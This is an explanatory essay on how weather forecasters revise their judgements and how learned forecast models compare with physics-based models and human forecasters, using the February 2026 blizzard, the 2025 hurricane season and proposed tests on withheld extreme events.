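Forecasters work from a mental model of what the atmosphere is doing and why. Data-frame theory describes how experienced people revise their mental models. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how such people make decisions at work, introduced the theory in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, according to *Data-Frame Theory* on his website. A frame is an explanation that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* adds that a few cues can be enough to suggest a frame.

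Suppose a forecaster sees falling pressure off the Carolinas and a deep trough to the west, and thinks a coastal storm may be forming. With this frame in mind, the forecaster checks the buoys offshore and the cold air inland. If the buoy readings are as expected, the forecaster adds detail to the frame. If the pressure stops falling, the forecaster may question the frame and perhaps replace it with another, such as a weak low heading out to sea.

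The characteristic error is to explain away whatever doesn't fit the frame. A ship reports unexpectedly low pressure, and the forecaster blames its barometer. Radar shows snow too far north, and the forecaster assumes that it evaporates before it reaches the ground. Each explanation may be reasonable, but together they can hide a wrong forecast, because a forecaster who dismisses the signs one at a time never considers their combined weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the frame is wrong, and each contrary sign is twice as likely if it is wrong as if it is right. One sign raises the chance to 18%. Four independent signs multiply the odds by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, which is a chance of 64%.

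Klein's premortem is a possible remedy. Team members imagine that their plan has failed, take two minutes to write down why, and then compare their reasons. Kahneman and Klein recommend it because organisations tend to suppress doubts once they have committed to a plan. A shift of forecasters could do the same with a forecast, though Kahneman and Klein don't discuss that use.

The theory describes how people revise their beliefs and doesn't measure how often they get the weather right. *FOCUS*, a report on military decision-making by Sieck, Klein and colleagues, presents data that appear to support it, but Klein was testing his own theory. Experts and novices seem to revise their frames in the same way, according to *How Experts Sensemake*, an internet forum discussion. If so, experts probably do better because they have more and better frames to choose from.

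### What statistical monitoring can find

Statistical monitoring compares many forecasts with what happened and tests whether the average error differs from zero. The number of independent forecasts it needs is about

n = ((z₁ + z₂) σ/δ)²

where δ is the bias to be found and σ the standard deviation of the daily errors. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% significance level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no bias. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists. For a bias of 0.5 K and daily errors with a standard deviation of 2 K, n is (2.8 × 4)², or about 125.

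Detecting this bias at one station with one forecast a day takes four months, and longer in practice because errors on neighbouring days tend to be alike. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute, MET Norway, issues quarterly summaries of how its models perform at weather stations. A quarter of daily forecasts from one station gives about ninety errors, which would reveal this bias only about 66% of the time even if the errors were independent. A bias of 2 K would take about eight forecasts to find.

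The bias takes much longer to detect if it occurs in only one type of weather. If it is 0.5 K on one day in five and zero otherwise, the average bias is 0.1 K, and a test on all days would need more than 3,000 forecasts. A test on the affected days alone would still need 125 forecasts, but these would accumulate in less than two years. The forecasters in Remes's study wanted this kind of sorting by weather type, and one wished for a way to look up how the models had performed in similar situations.

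Comparing two models on the same days is faster, because both tend to make large errors on the same difficult days. If the difference between their errors has a standard deviation of only 1 K, about 31 forecasts are enough to show that one has shifted by 0.5 K relative to the other. Testing many places at once also saves time, which is how ECMWF needed only two months of trials to find the effects of its 2026 upgrade on learned models. But anyone who repeats the test every day needs a stricter threshold to avoid frequent false alarms.

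A forecaster can act on a single physical inconsistency, such as snow in the forecast when a deep layer of air above the ground is well above freezing. This also produces false alarms. Suppose that 50 in 1,000 forecasts are seriously wrong, and that a forecaster questions 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. The forecaster then questions 40 wrong forecasts and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of the doubts are justified. That may be acceptable if each doubt leads to a few minutes of checking, but it would do harm if the forecaster rewrote the forecast every time.

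### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, known for demonstrating errors of intuition, and Klein, who admired the intuition of firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted.

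Experts can rely on real cues that they can't name. Kahneman and Klein describe intensive care nurses who recognised infections in newborn babies before blood tests detected them, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses closely about particular cases and found a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature. Questioning forecasters in the same way might reveal some of what they know.

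Routine weather forecasting meets both conditions well, because similar situations recur and the outcome is known within a day or so. But skill at one forecasting task may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1997 study by Stewart, Roebber and Bosart in which forecasters predicted ordinary temperature and precipitation more successfully than hail.

Judging a model's reliability is a separate skill from judging the weather, and it doesn't last as long because an upgrade can suddenly make it out of date. Retraining can change a learned model just as abruptly.

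Unprecedented events offer few familiar cues and almost no feedback. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. A forecaster facing a heatwave far beyond any on record is in much the same position.

A forecaster facing unprecedented weather may still be able to tell that something is unusual. Kahneman and Klein count recognising an anomaly as a mark of genuine expertise. They distinguish this from knowing whether one's own intuition is correct, which even experts do badly. This suggests that a forecaster's sense that a forecast looks wrong is a reason to check it, but there is much weaker support for any figure the forecaster would substitute.

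Algorithms do better than people where cues are weak because they apply the cues consistently, so a bias of half a degree is best handled statistically. Kahneman and Klein also insist that people supervise algorithms and watch for changes in the environment. But people become less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions, a tendency called automation bias. This resembles the habit Snellman complained about in 1977.

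### How learned guidance changes the checks

Learned and physics-based models often start from the same analysis, so comparing that analysis with observations tests both at once. But this check can miss a fault that is only in the learned model. For example, when ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade made GraphCast less accurate, a forecaster who compared the new analyses with satellite and station readings would have had no particular reason to suspect the loss of accuracy.

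Steadiness from run to run may also be weaker evidence that a forecast is right. A model that forecasts an average of possible outcomes should change less between runs than one that picks a single outcome, even if it is no better at forecasting the extreme. Agreement between learned models is weak reassurance too, since they tend to miss the same record-breaking events.

A forecast map can also look plausible when its fields are inconsistent with one another, as the winds and pressures were in FourCastNet's cyclones. People are unlikely to spot this by eye, but software could calculate the mismatch for every forecast. An alarm based on that mismatch would need testing before anyone relied on it, because it would also go off for forecasts that got a storm's strength about right.

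### What Norwegian forecasters ask of a new model

Remes and colleagues held workshops with 50 forecasters at MET Norway's three main offices, in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo, between April 2024 and June 2025. Forecasters wrote a type of weather or a model on a sticky note and placed it on a board with two axes, one for how good they thought the guidance was and the other for how confident they were in that opinion.

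About 81% of the notes expressed confidence, and 60% expressed a poor opinion of the guidance. Forecasters were generally surer of their criticism than of their praise. They considered fog, cloud and showers badly forecast, and said that the models were too warm on the coldest winter nights. Several of these opinions agree with known faults in the models, which suggests that forecasters learn about real faults from experience on shift. But the workshops didn't test whether anyone could tell in advance which forecast would fail.

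The forecasters named experience on shift as their most important source of knowledge about the models. They also learned from colleagues, organised training, and verification reports and tools.

In Bergen and Oslo, the organisers also asked forecasters what it would take to trust data-driven forecasts as much as physics-based ones. Forecasters wanted the data-driven forecasts to score at least as well against observations, and wanted to see case studies of rare and extreme weather as well as average scores. They asked which extremes the training data included, and wanted output that was physically realistic and consistent across variables. They also wanted to run the new models beside the old ones for at least 6–12 months.

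Six months of daily forecasts would be enough to detect a general bias of 0.5 K, if the errors were independent. Forecasters would learn much less about extremes. An event that happens at a given place once in 20 years has a 5% chance of occurring there during a one-year trial, so most of the evidence would have to come from other places or past cases.

The study covers one weather service and draws on short notes and informal discussions led by people who develop and verify the models. It records what forecasters said would earn their trust, which may differ from how they behave on a busy shift. Remes and colleagues note that very few studies have looked at how forecasters use models.

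American forecasters had less time to get used to their own service's learned models. NOAA announced the models in December 2025, and its forecasters were using them for a large winter storm by late January, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As massive winter storm hits, NWS has been using new AI-powered forecasts* (2026).

### The blizzard of February 2026

On 22 and 23 February 2026, a storm off the US east coast left nearly 20 inches of snow in New York's Central Park and 37.9 inches in Providence, Rhode Island, where the previous record was 28.6. On 16 February, six days ahead, the US Weather Prediction Center had mentioned "some potential" for a coastal low, according to the University of Maryland's *Blizzard Slames Northeast, Smashes Records* (2026).

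Forecasters then spent most of the week unsure. On 17 February, Weatherboy reported that GFS had shown a snowstorm for several runs and that the European physics-based model had only just begun to show one. The next day, the National Weather Service's *Weather Summary for Maine and New Hampshire* (2026), written by the office in Gray, Maine, said the latest guidance favoured keeping the heaviest snow offshore. On 19 February, The Washington Times (2026) quoted another office describing a "high energy but low predictability pattern".

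In a briefing early on 20 February, the National Weather Service office covering Philadelphia and much of New Jersey still called the uncertainty high, explaining that a track further south-east would bring only light snow and less wind (National Weather Service, 2026). That day GFS forecast a low of 958 hPa and the European model one of about 972 hPa, according to Climate Impact Company's *SUN/MON Northeast Coastal Storm Could Produce Blizzard Conditions*. The storm's pressure on the morning of Monday 23 February was 966 hPa, between the two forecasts. By 5 p.m. on 21 February, 36 hours after the first briefing, the office had high confidence in a major storm and was extending its blizzard warnings, according to the National Weather Service's *February 22-23 Winter Storm* (2026).

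Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) explains part of the delay. Many forecasters distrusted GFS because of its past performance, and it was alone in predicting such a severe storm, so they waited until Friday afternoon to mention more than a foot of snow for parts of New York. They had reason to be cautious, even if in hindsight they seem to have explained away a contrary sign. GFS also overstated the threat in parts of the Mid-Atlantic, and a forecaster who warned the public whenever one model stood alone would raise many false alarms. David Stark, of the office responsible for New York City, gave this reason for waiting in Claims Journal's *AI Got Beat by Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg report.

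Forecasters could not observe the storm itself early enough to check the guidance. Its central pressure was still 1007 hPa at 7 a.m. on Sunday, and it fell by 41 hPa in the next 24 hours. To check any earlier, they had to look at the ingredients, such as the trough and the cold air, before they combined.

Commentators drew opposite lessons about learned models from the 2026 blizzard. Bloomberg's headline said AI had lost. Sutherland (2026), in *How AI Beat the Old Guard*, pointed out that on 17 February ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, showed heavy snow for New York when its physics-based model showed no storm. The Eyewall's *Recapping the mammoth Blizzard of 2026* (2026) explains how the forecasts could support either view. AIFS had a strong signal for the storm on Tuesday morning, lost it that night and didn't fully recover it until Friday. GFS forecast the storm throughout. ECMWF's physics-based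 model did worst of the three and still forecast too little precipitation six hours ahead.

The storm is therefore poor evidence that learned models fail where physics-based ones succeed. It was only the ninth-largest snowstorm on record in Central Park, although Simon (2026) calls it a gray swan in *AI and weather forecasts*. The European physics-based model also did worse than AIFS, its learned counterpart. On Friday morning, the American learned model's precipitation forecast resembled that of GFS, and AIFS was only somewhat better than the European physics-based model. The two centres' starting analyses may have mattered more than the type of model, though one storm can't establish that.

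Forecasters had little time to absorb this, because by Tuesday 24 February the GFS and the European physics-based model both showed signs of another storm early the following week. A new European AI model showed a lower threat.

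## Whether forecasters improve on guidance in unusual weather

Before the blizzard of February 2026, forecasters had to choose between models that disagreed, but one storm can't show whether such choices usually improve the forecast. A better test is to compare the accuracy of forecasters' predictions with that of the guidance they had at the time. In the United States, the Weather Prediction Center, which forecasts rain and temperature for the whole country, and the National Hurricane Center (NHC) both publish such comparisons.

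### Rain and temperature before learned models

In 2014, Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared their own centre's forecasts with several kinds of guidance. For rain they used the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If a forecast puts an inch of rain in 100 grid cells and an inch falls in 100 cells, but only 40 cells are in both groups, the score is 40/160, or 0.25. The American GFS model scored 0.25 in 2012 for forecasts of an inch or more of rain within the first day.

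Over two decades, the forecasters' scores for that amount were 20–40% higher than those of the two main American models. Between 2008 and 2012 they were 5–15% higher than those of ECMWF's single forecast. But these were raw models, which are easier to beat than corrected ones. The centre also had an automatic product that blended several models and ensembles and adjusted the result for bias. In 2012 it scored about as well as the forecasters, and it was ready an hour before their version.

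The study used three inches of rain in a day as its example of a high-impact event. For the first day, the forecasters beat ECMWF's model in both 2011 and 2012, but again did not beat the automatic blend. Three days ahead, they had no significant advantage over any of the competitive guidance.

The most interesting result for unusual weather is that forecasters improved temperature guidance more when they made large changes to it. They could start from statistically corrected GFS output (MOS) and change it. Small changes reduced the error by about 5%, while changes of more than 8 °F (4.4 °C), which were rare, reduced it by about 15%. Novak and colleagues sorted these cases by what the forecaster did, not by how the weather turned out, so the 15% figure also includes large changes that made the forecast worse.

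It has two weaknesses as evidence of judgement. A large departure from MOS is not necessarily a large departure from normal weather. The forecasters could also see ECMWF's forecasts, so some of their best changes may have come from trusting a better model. For days five to seven, the bias-corrected average of ECMWF's ensemble beat the forecasters. Their software let them choose how much weight to give each bias-corrected model, so in hindsight they would have done better to give this one all the weight and make no further changes.

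Novak and colleagues asked whether human forecasts were still superior. They worked at the centre, so their doubts are more convincing than their praise would have been. But they measured only two kinds of weather, and their comparison with corrected guidance covered at most two years. They also thought forecasters might still be needed in unusual situations.

### The hurricane season of 2025

The National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast for each Atlantic and eastern Pacific cyclone every six hours. In 2025 its forecasters used learned models in their daily work for the first time, including Google DeepMind's cyclone model. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the season's errors. Many model runs finish after the official forecast is due. To compare that forecast with guidance that was available in time, the report replaces each late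 run with the previous one, shifted to match the storm's current position and strength.

The table shows average errors for forecasts made three days ahead. HCCA is a consensus of several models, weighted by past performance and corrected for their biases. HAFS-A is one of two versions of the American hurricane model.

| Forecast | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic intensity (knots) | Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) |
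|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 81.4 | 52.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| DeepMind ensemble average | 66.5 | 45.3 | 14.6 | 12.9 |
| HCCA | 87.4 | 57.3 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 102.7 | 71.0 | 29.6 | 20.3 |
| GFS | 128.6 | 78.2 | 25.8 | 17.1 |
| HAFS-A | 107.1 | 85.4 | 16.2 | 13.8 |

The forecasters beat every physics-based model in the table on both measures, and they also beat the consensus, but DeepMind's model beat them on track. Its Atlantic errors were 15–18% smaller than the official ones from one to three days ahead, although the report calls its lead there slight. At five days, the official forecast was a little better in the Atlantic, but DeepMind's error was 22% smaller in the eastern Pacific.

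The forecasters did better on intensity. In the eastern Pacific they had smaller errors than DeepMind's model at every lead time. In the Atlantic their error at twelve hours was 6.1 knots, compared with 7.1 for DeepMind's model, and the two were nearly level after that. Forecasters may have this short-range advantage because they can use aircraft and satellite readings that arrive after a model run has started.

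Forecasters could have reduced their track errors by copying DeepMind's model, but nobody knew in advance how well it would do in its first season, and it was not always available on time. The sample is also small. The comparison of Atlantic forecasts three days ahead has about 100 cases, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm. It omits the season's first two storms because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available.

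Wallace Hogsett, the hurricane center's science operations officer, claims in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. This agrees with the center's comparison of Atlantic track forecasts over 2023–2025, in which the best single model, ECMWF's, had about 5% less skill than the official forecast, but that comparison does not include DeepMind's model. The claim is wrong for track forecasts in 2025 at most lead times.

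Preliminary figures for 2026 show the same pattern. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports calculations by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, for storms up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, for which HCCA did best.

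### The value of a steady forecast

Average error does not measure consistency from one forecast to the next, which forecasters deliberately maintain. An official who orders an evacuation and then sees the forecast track swing away, and back again six hours later, may be slower to act next time. The center's forecasters therefore move a track gradually until they are sure that a shift is real, and accept some loss of accuracy.

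DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast over the life of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. But DeepMind's early forecasts jumped around, while the official track moved steadily east. According to Local 10, the analyst Franklin thinks the official forecast settled on the right track sooner, though this is one person's view of a single storm.

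Steadiness by itself is weak evidence that a person is needed, because a program could also produce a steadier track by averaging the last few runs of DeepMind's model, though it would respond late to real changes. A fair test would compare the official forecasts with a smoothed version of the model. Neither Franklin's figures nor the center's report includes that comparison.

### Storms that strengthen rapidly

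Rapid intensification, an increase of at least 30 knots in a cyclone's strongest winds in 24 hours, is among the hardest things to forecast. It is also where the case that forecasters improve on guidance looks strongest. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, found that the official forecasts detected more episodes in that year's Atlantic storms than any real-time model, including DeepMind's. The official forecasts also had the highest critical success index, which has the same formula as the threat score.

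However, the comparison covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, so the index omits false alarms in storms that never did. This is a form of the forecaster's dilemma. In an invented example, ten episodes occur. A bold forecaster predicts six of them and raises two false alarms in the same storms, for a score of 6/12, or 0.50. A cautious model predicts four and raises no false alarms, for a score of 0.40. If the forecaster also predicted six episodes in storms that never intensified rapidly, the forecaster's score over all storms would be 6/18, or 0.33, which is lower than the model's.

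A second comparison in the full 2025 report is fairer, because it covers cases in which rapid intensification either occurred or was forecast. For the Atlantic in 2023–2025, the official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best for the first 36 hours, but some consensus forecasts and regional hurricane models were more accurate at longer lead times. The sample begins two years before the center began using DeepMind's model operationally, so it provides little evidence of whether forecasters improve on learned guidance.

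### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with sustained winds of 160 knots. This tied the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall, according to preliminary figures in Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. The hurricane center publishes a written discussion with every forecast, so readers can follow how its forecasters used the learned model as the storm developed.

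On the morning of 24 October, Melissa was a lopsided tropical storm with winds of 40 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025) forecast winds of 130 knots four days later. The forecaster, Philippe Papin, noted that every member of DeepMind's ensemble reached at least Category 4 and that the members differed mainly in when rapid strengthening began. His forecast was higher than most of the guidance but close to DeepMind's average.

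A day later, about 40 of the ensemble's 50 members reached Category 5, much as in earlier runs. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain. He forecast a peak of 135 knots, just below the Category 5 threshold of 137 knots. He also set aside the GFS track, which had been too far east since the storm formed.

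Six hours later he raised the peak to 140 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) gives his reasons. An eye was becoming visible on satellite images and radar, and a microwave image showed a ring around the centre that often precedes rapid strengthening. HAFS-A now also forecast Category 5, as four-fifths of DeepMind's ensemble members still did. Even this forecast was too low. By five the next morning Melissa's winds had reached an estimated 120 knots, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20* (2025), but Papin had forecast only 115 knots for that afternoon.

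Papin compared the learned model with other guidance and with observations, and waited for physical signs before accepting its most extreme outcome. Waiting made little difference here, since the two forecasts of 25 October differed by only five knots. Over Melissa's lifetime, Reinhart reports, the official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead. DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better.

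Cangialosi and colleagues think that learned ensembles and better regional models gave forecasters the confidence to predict such extreme strengthening. This is plausible, but nobody can know what Papin, who is also one of the preview's three authors, would have forecast without those models. They credit the center with almost three days' notice that Melissa would come ashore at Category 5. This slightly overstates the forecast of 25 October, which put the Category 5 peak offshore and had Melissa at 130 knots, or Category 4, at the last forecast point before the coast.

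Melissa is a good example of forecasters and a learned model working together on an extreme storm. But it only tied the record for strength at landfall, so it doesn't show how either would perform on a storm stronger than any on record.

### Where forecasters went wrong

The official forecasts also had clear failures that season. They had large intensity errors for Hurricane Humberto while it was strengthening rapidly, and they predicted that Jerry would strengthen when it didn't. In the eastern Pacific, they underestimated how quickly Hurricane Erick would intensify before it struck southern Mexico. Early forecasts for Imelda brought the storm closer to the south-eastern United States than it came, though they never showed a landfall there. A large error doesn't prove that the forecasters made the guidance worse, since the guidance may have been just as wrong.

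Forecasts of intensity and rain give little sign that forecasters habitually exaggerate danger. Their intensity forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were, on average, one or two knots too high up to two days ahead, but almost nine knots too low at five days. The Weather Prediction Center's rain forecasts also tended to be too low. Novak and colleagues found that its forecasters, like most of the guidance, predicted three inches of rain much too seldom three days ahead. A NOAA summary of a study by Ellen Sukovich and colleagues also reports that forecast amounts of extreme rain tended to be lower in the upper Midwest and the south-west. These results don't cover public warnings, where the pressure to play safe may be stronger.

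It is harder to measure how much forecasters copy the models. From 1993 to 2012, the Weather Prediction Center's yearly rain scores rose and fell with those of the two American models, with correlations of about 0.9. Novak and colleagues conclude that better models made the forecasters better. Some of the correlation probably comes from the weather, since forecasters and models both score better in years when storms are easy to predict. The forecasters' lead over ECMWF's model nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012, which would not have happened if they had merely copied it. Novak and colleagues partly credit a new practice of starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confident. They also repeat a warning much like Snellman's, that automation may erode forecasters' skill.

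### Why the comparisons don't settle the question

Forecasters see the guidance before they issue a forecast, so their scores include its skill. To measure what forecasters add, researchers have to subtract that skill, and the result depends on which guidance they choose. Hurricane forecasters look excellent against GFS, but on some tracks they look worse than if they had left the forecast from DeepMind's model unchanged. Among a dozen models, one will often beat the official forecast by luck, and a forecaster can't know in advance which one. A fair benchmark therefore has to be a model or consensus that the researcher chose before the season.

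People also improve the guidance itself. When Humberto and Imelda were close together in September 2025, the hurricane center sent an aircraft around both storms on one flight, a strategy no one had used before, to give the models better data. If the flights made the models more accurate, that improvement counts as the models' own when forecasters are compared with them. The final tracks and strengths used to score both also depend partly on human judgement, because the center's specialists draw them up after each storm by smoothing the observations.

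Comparing years doesn't separate the two contributions either. In 2024, the last season before learned models entered the center's operations, official Atlantic track errors were the lowest on record at every lead time, as Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found. In 2025, with learned models available, the Atlantic set no records, while the eastern Pacific set several. The center allows for such differences by comparing each forecast with a simple statistical one based on past storms and the current storm's motion:

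skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline error three days ahead was 293.6 nautical miles and the official error was 85.2, a skill of 71%. In the eastern Pacific, baseline errors were 5–15% smaller than usual at most lead times, so some of the records there came from storms that were easier to forecast.

Rare events provide very few cases for testing whether forecasters improve on a model. Suppose forecasters reduce a model's intensity error during rapid intensification by 2 knots on average, and the difference between their error and the model's varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 8 knots. By the formula used earlier for detecting a bias, an 80% chance of detecting the gain would require about 125 independent cases. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025, more than in an average year, so the test would need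 at least five seasons. Few models will stay unchanged that long. By September 2026, Google had already moved on to an experimental version based on WeatherNext 3.

The comparisons also score single values. The DeepMind forecast in the hurricane center's tables is the average of its ensemble, so it leaves out much of what was useful about the ensemble's forecast for Melissa, in which four in five members reached Category 5. To measure what a forecaster adds to an ensemble, researchers would need to score the forecaster's own probabilities and the ensemble's on all days. Forecasters did give probabilities in Snellman's 1975 rain competition, but it compared them with the guidance of that time.

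None of these studies measures whether forecasters improve on a learned ensemble when heat, cold or wind breaks a record. Novak and colleagues finished their work before such ensembles existed, and the hurricane reports cover only cyclones. The tests by Wessel, Van Velthoven and their colleagues cover record-breaking weather but include no human forecasts.

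## Tests, training data and hybrid systems for unseen events

Weather services have to decide how far to trust learned models before enough rare events have occurred to test them. Researchers can test a model sooner by leaving known extremes out of its training data and checking whether it can forecast them. They are also trying to make the models better at forecasting such events, by adding simulated extremes to the training data or combining the models with physics-based ones.

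### Hiding famous events from a model

In *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, Nath and Palmer (2026) called for more rigorous testing before public forecasting agencies adopt learned models widely. Their proposal is called AI Retraining Without Iconic Events, or AIRWIE (Gizmodo, *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather*). Modellers would agree on a set of extreme events from around the world, leave them out of the training data and use them only for testing. In *More extreme weather is coming*, Nath (2026) suggested including the Great Storm of 1987 in southern England and Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. An event would qualify if it broke a record or was highly unusual, regardless of how well it was forecast.

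Researchers already test models on years after the training data end, but developers later retrain the models on those years. Developers had apparently trained the operational GraphCast on the 2020 records that Zhang and colleagues used to test it. If developers agreed on a list of test events, they would leave those events out of the training data for every new version, and they could choose them from all the extremes since 1979. Modellers have agreed on training data before, in Henn and colleagues' comparison of climate models.

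Choosing events by how unusual they were avoids a bias towards storms that did damage because the forecast missed them, but a model that always exaggerated would still do well on a list of extremes. To counter this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, modellers would also have to withhold some ordinary weather, including storms that looked threatening and came to nothing. Results from a short list would also depend heavily on luck. If two equally good models forecast 20 independent events, a given one would forecast 14 or more of them better than the other about 6% of the time. A model tested on a storm from 1987 would have trained on the warmer decades that followed, so the test would reveal little about how well it forecasts in a changing climate.

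The main drawback is the need to retrain. One training run can leave out the whole list, but each new design needs its own run, and Sun and colleagues judged even one run of GraphCast from scratch too expensive. Developers would probably also want to train the operational version on the famous events, which are some of their best examples of extremes. They would then need two versions, and the test would assess the design and training method rather than the exact model that issues forecasts.

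Similar events left in the training data, even from another ocean, could spoil the test by allowing translocation. A model trained without Sandy might therefore forecast Sandy well because it had learned from another storm that merged with a trough in the jet stream. That result would still be useful, because a model in service has those precedents too, but it wouldn't show that the model can extrapolate.

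A stricter test would exclude the full duration of every event of the same kind and strength, but this could remove a large part of the archive. A good compromise would be to train one version of the model without the listed events and another without those events or the ones most similar to them. If "most similar" were defined beforehand, the difference between the two versions' forecasts would measure how much the model relied on precedents.

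*Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) offers a test that is easier to run, because its shared case studies need no retraining. Users can compare archived forecasts from AIFS Single, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the second version of FourCastNet by type of event, region, period or single case. But if an event falls within a model's training years, a good forecast may partly reflect memorisation. Messori and colleagues call the benchmark an important step. They want evaluations to report results separately for extremes inside and outside the training range, start all models from the same initial state and check forecasts against data independent of every model, such as weather station observations.

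The coming winter may provide a test that no model can have been trained on. According to Nath, NOAA's Climate Prediction Center gives a 69% chance that the present El Niño will be stronger than any since 1950. Forecasts published now would be free of hindsight, but they would cover only one event.

### Simulating what the archive lacks

Fast Company Middle East quotes a researcher who would "sprinkle" extreme events from physics-based models into the training data alongside real weather. But ordinary simulations rarely produce such events either. Researchers have to run a climate model for at least 10,000 simulated years to study a heatwave that happens once in 1,000 years.

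Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, describe a shortcut called AI+RES. They used PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, to produce week-long heatwaves over France and the American Midwest:

1. Train a learned emulator, a fast imitation of PlaSim, on 100 years of its simulated weather.
2. Start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July from almost identical states.
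3. Every five days, use the emulator to make 100 quick forecasts from each run, and average the temperature they predict for the first week of August.
4. Once the runs have spread apart, copy those with the hottest predictions and stop those with the coolest, keeping the total at 400. Alter each copy slightly so that it develops differently.
5. Let PlaSim finish the runs, then weight the results to undo the effect of the copying.

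The weighting turns a deliberately skewed sample into a probability:

P(A ≥ a) ≈ (w̄/N) Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ ≥ a} exp(−Vᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Aᵢ the week's average temperature in run i and a the threshold. Vᵢ is the run's scaled score at the last selection. Runs with high scores were more likely to be copied, so each counts for less. The factor w̄ comes from the earlier selections and keeps the probabilities adding up to about one.

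In an invented example with a single selection, 8 of the 400 runs look promising and the algorithm makes 10 copies of each. Each copy then counts as a tenth of a run. If 20 of the 80 copies end in an extreme heatwave, the estimated probability is 20 × 0.1/400, or 0.5%. Without copying, about two of the eight runs would have ended that way, giving the same estimate from a tenth as many heatwaves.

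With 400 runs, AI+RES matched the heatwave frequencies in a reference set of 50,000 ordinary runs, even for the rarest heatwaves. A set of 400 ordinary runs was accurate only for heatwaves expected at least once every 50 years or so. For events expected once in 10,000 years, AI+RES was typically about 100 times more efficient than ordinary runs, though the gain was closer to 10 times for one measure over France.

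An older version of the algorithm, which copied whichever runs were already hot, produced nothing rarer than a once-in-a-century heatwave, wrongly suggesting an upper limit. When the emulator simulated 50,000 summers on its own, it got the frequency wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade. It could still rank the PlaSim runs well enough to guide the search.

Lancelin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how closely PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones. They chose a simple model with an unchanging climate so that they would have enough computing power for the reference runs. Their emulator also leaves out soil moisture, which strongly affects summer heat.

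### Altering real hurricanes

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for an extreme outcome close to weather that had happened. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and reached Nova Scotia. They looked for small changes to the starting state of the forecast that would have sent the storm to the US coast, as happened with Sandy. They used NeuralGCM, the hybrid of equations and a neural network, because a computer can work out how each number in its starting state affects the forecast.

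The procedure runs NeuralGCM forward for two days from ERA5 and calculates a penalty:

J = (h − g)² + αᵢ × mean[(T − T_ERA5)²] + αₜ × mean[(Z₁ − Z₀)²]

The first term compares h, the forecast height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface near where Sandy came ashore, with g, a very low target height that corresponds to a deep storm. The second grows as the starting temperatures, T, differ more from those in ERA5. The third discourages unrealistic starting states by penalising large changes in the heights of the pressure surfaces, Z, during the first hour. The program then uses gradient descent, shifting the starting state slightly in the direction that lowers J, and repeats the cycle 1,000 times.

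The altered Fiona turned sharply west and deepened to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Four other hurricanes produced similar storms, with pressures of 922–936 hPa. Changes to Fiona itself mattered less than changes to its surroundings, above all to a trough in the jet stream that drew the hurricane in and merged with it.

Hakim and Agrawal admit that the method gives no probabilities. None of 1,000 forecasts from randomly altered starting states came close to the 919 hPa storm, and the storm's trough was about as cold as any on record nearby at that time of year. The result also depends on how heavily the penalty weighs changes to the starting state. Increasing that weight tenfold weakened the storm to 950 hPa, and setting it to zero deepened the storm to 896 hPa.

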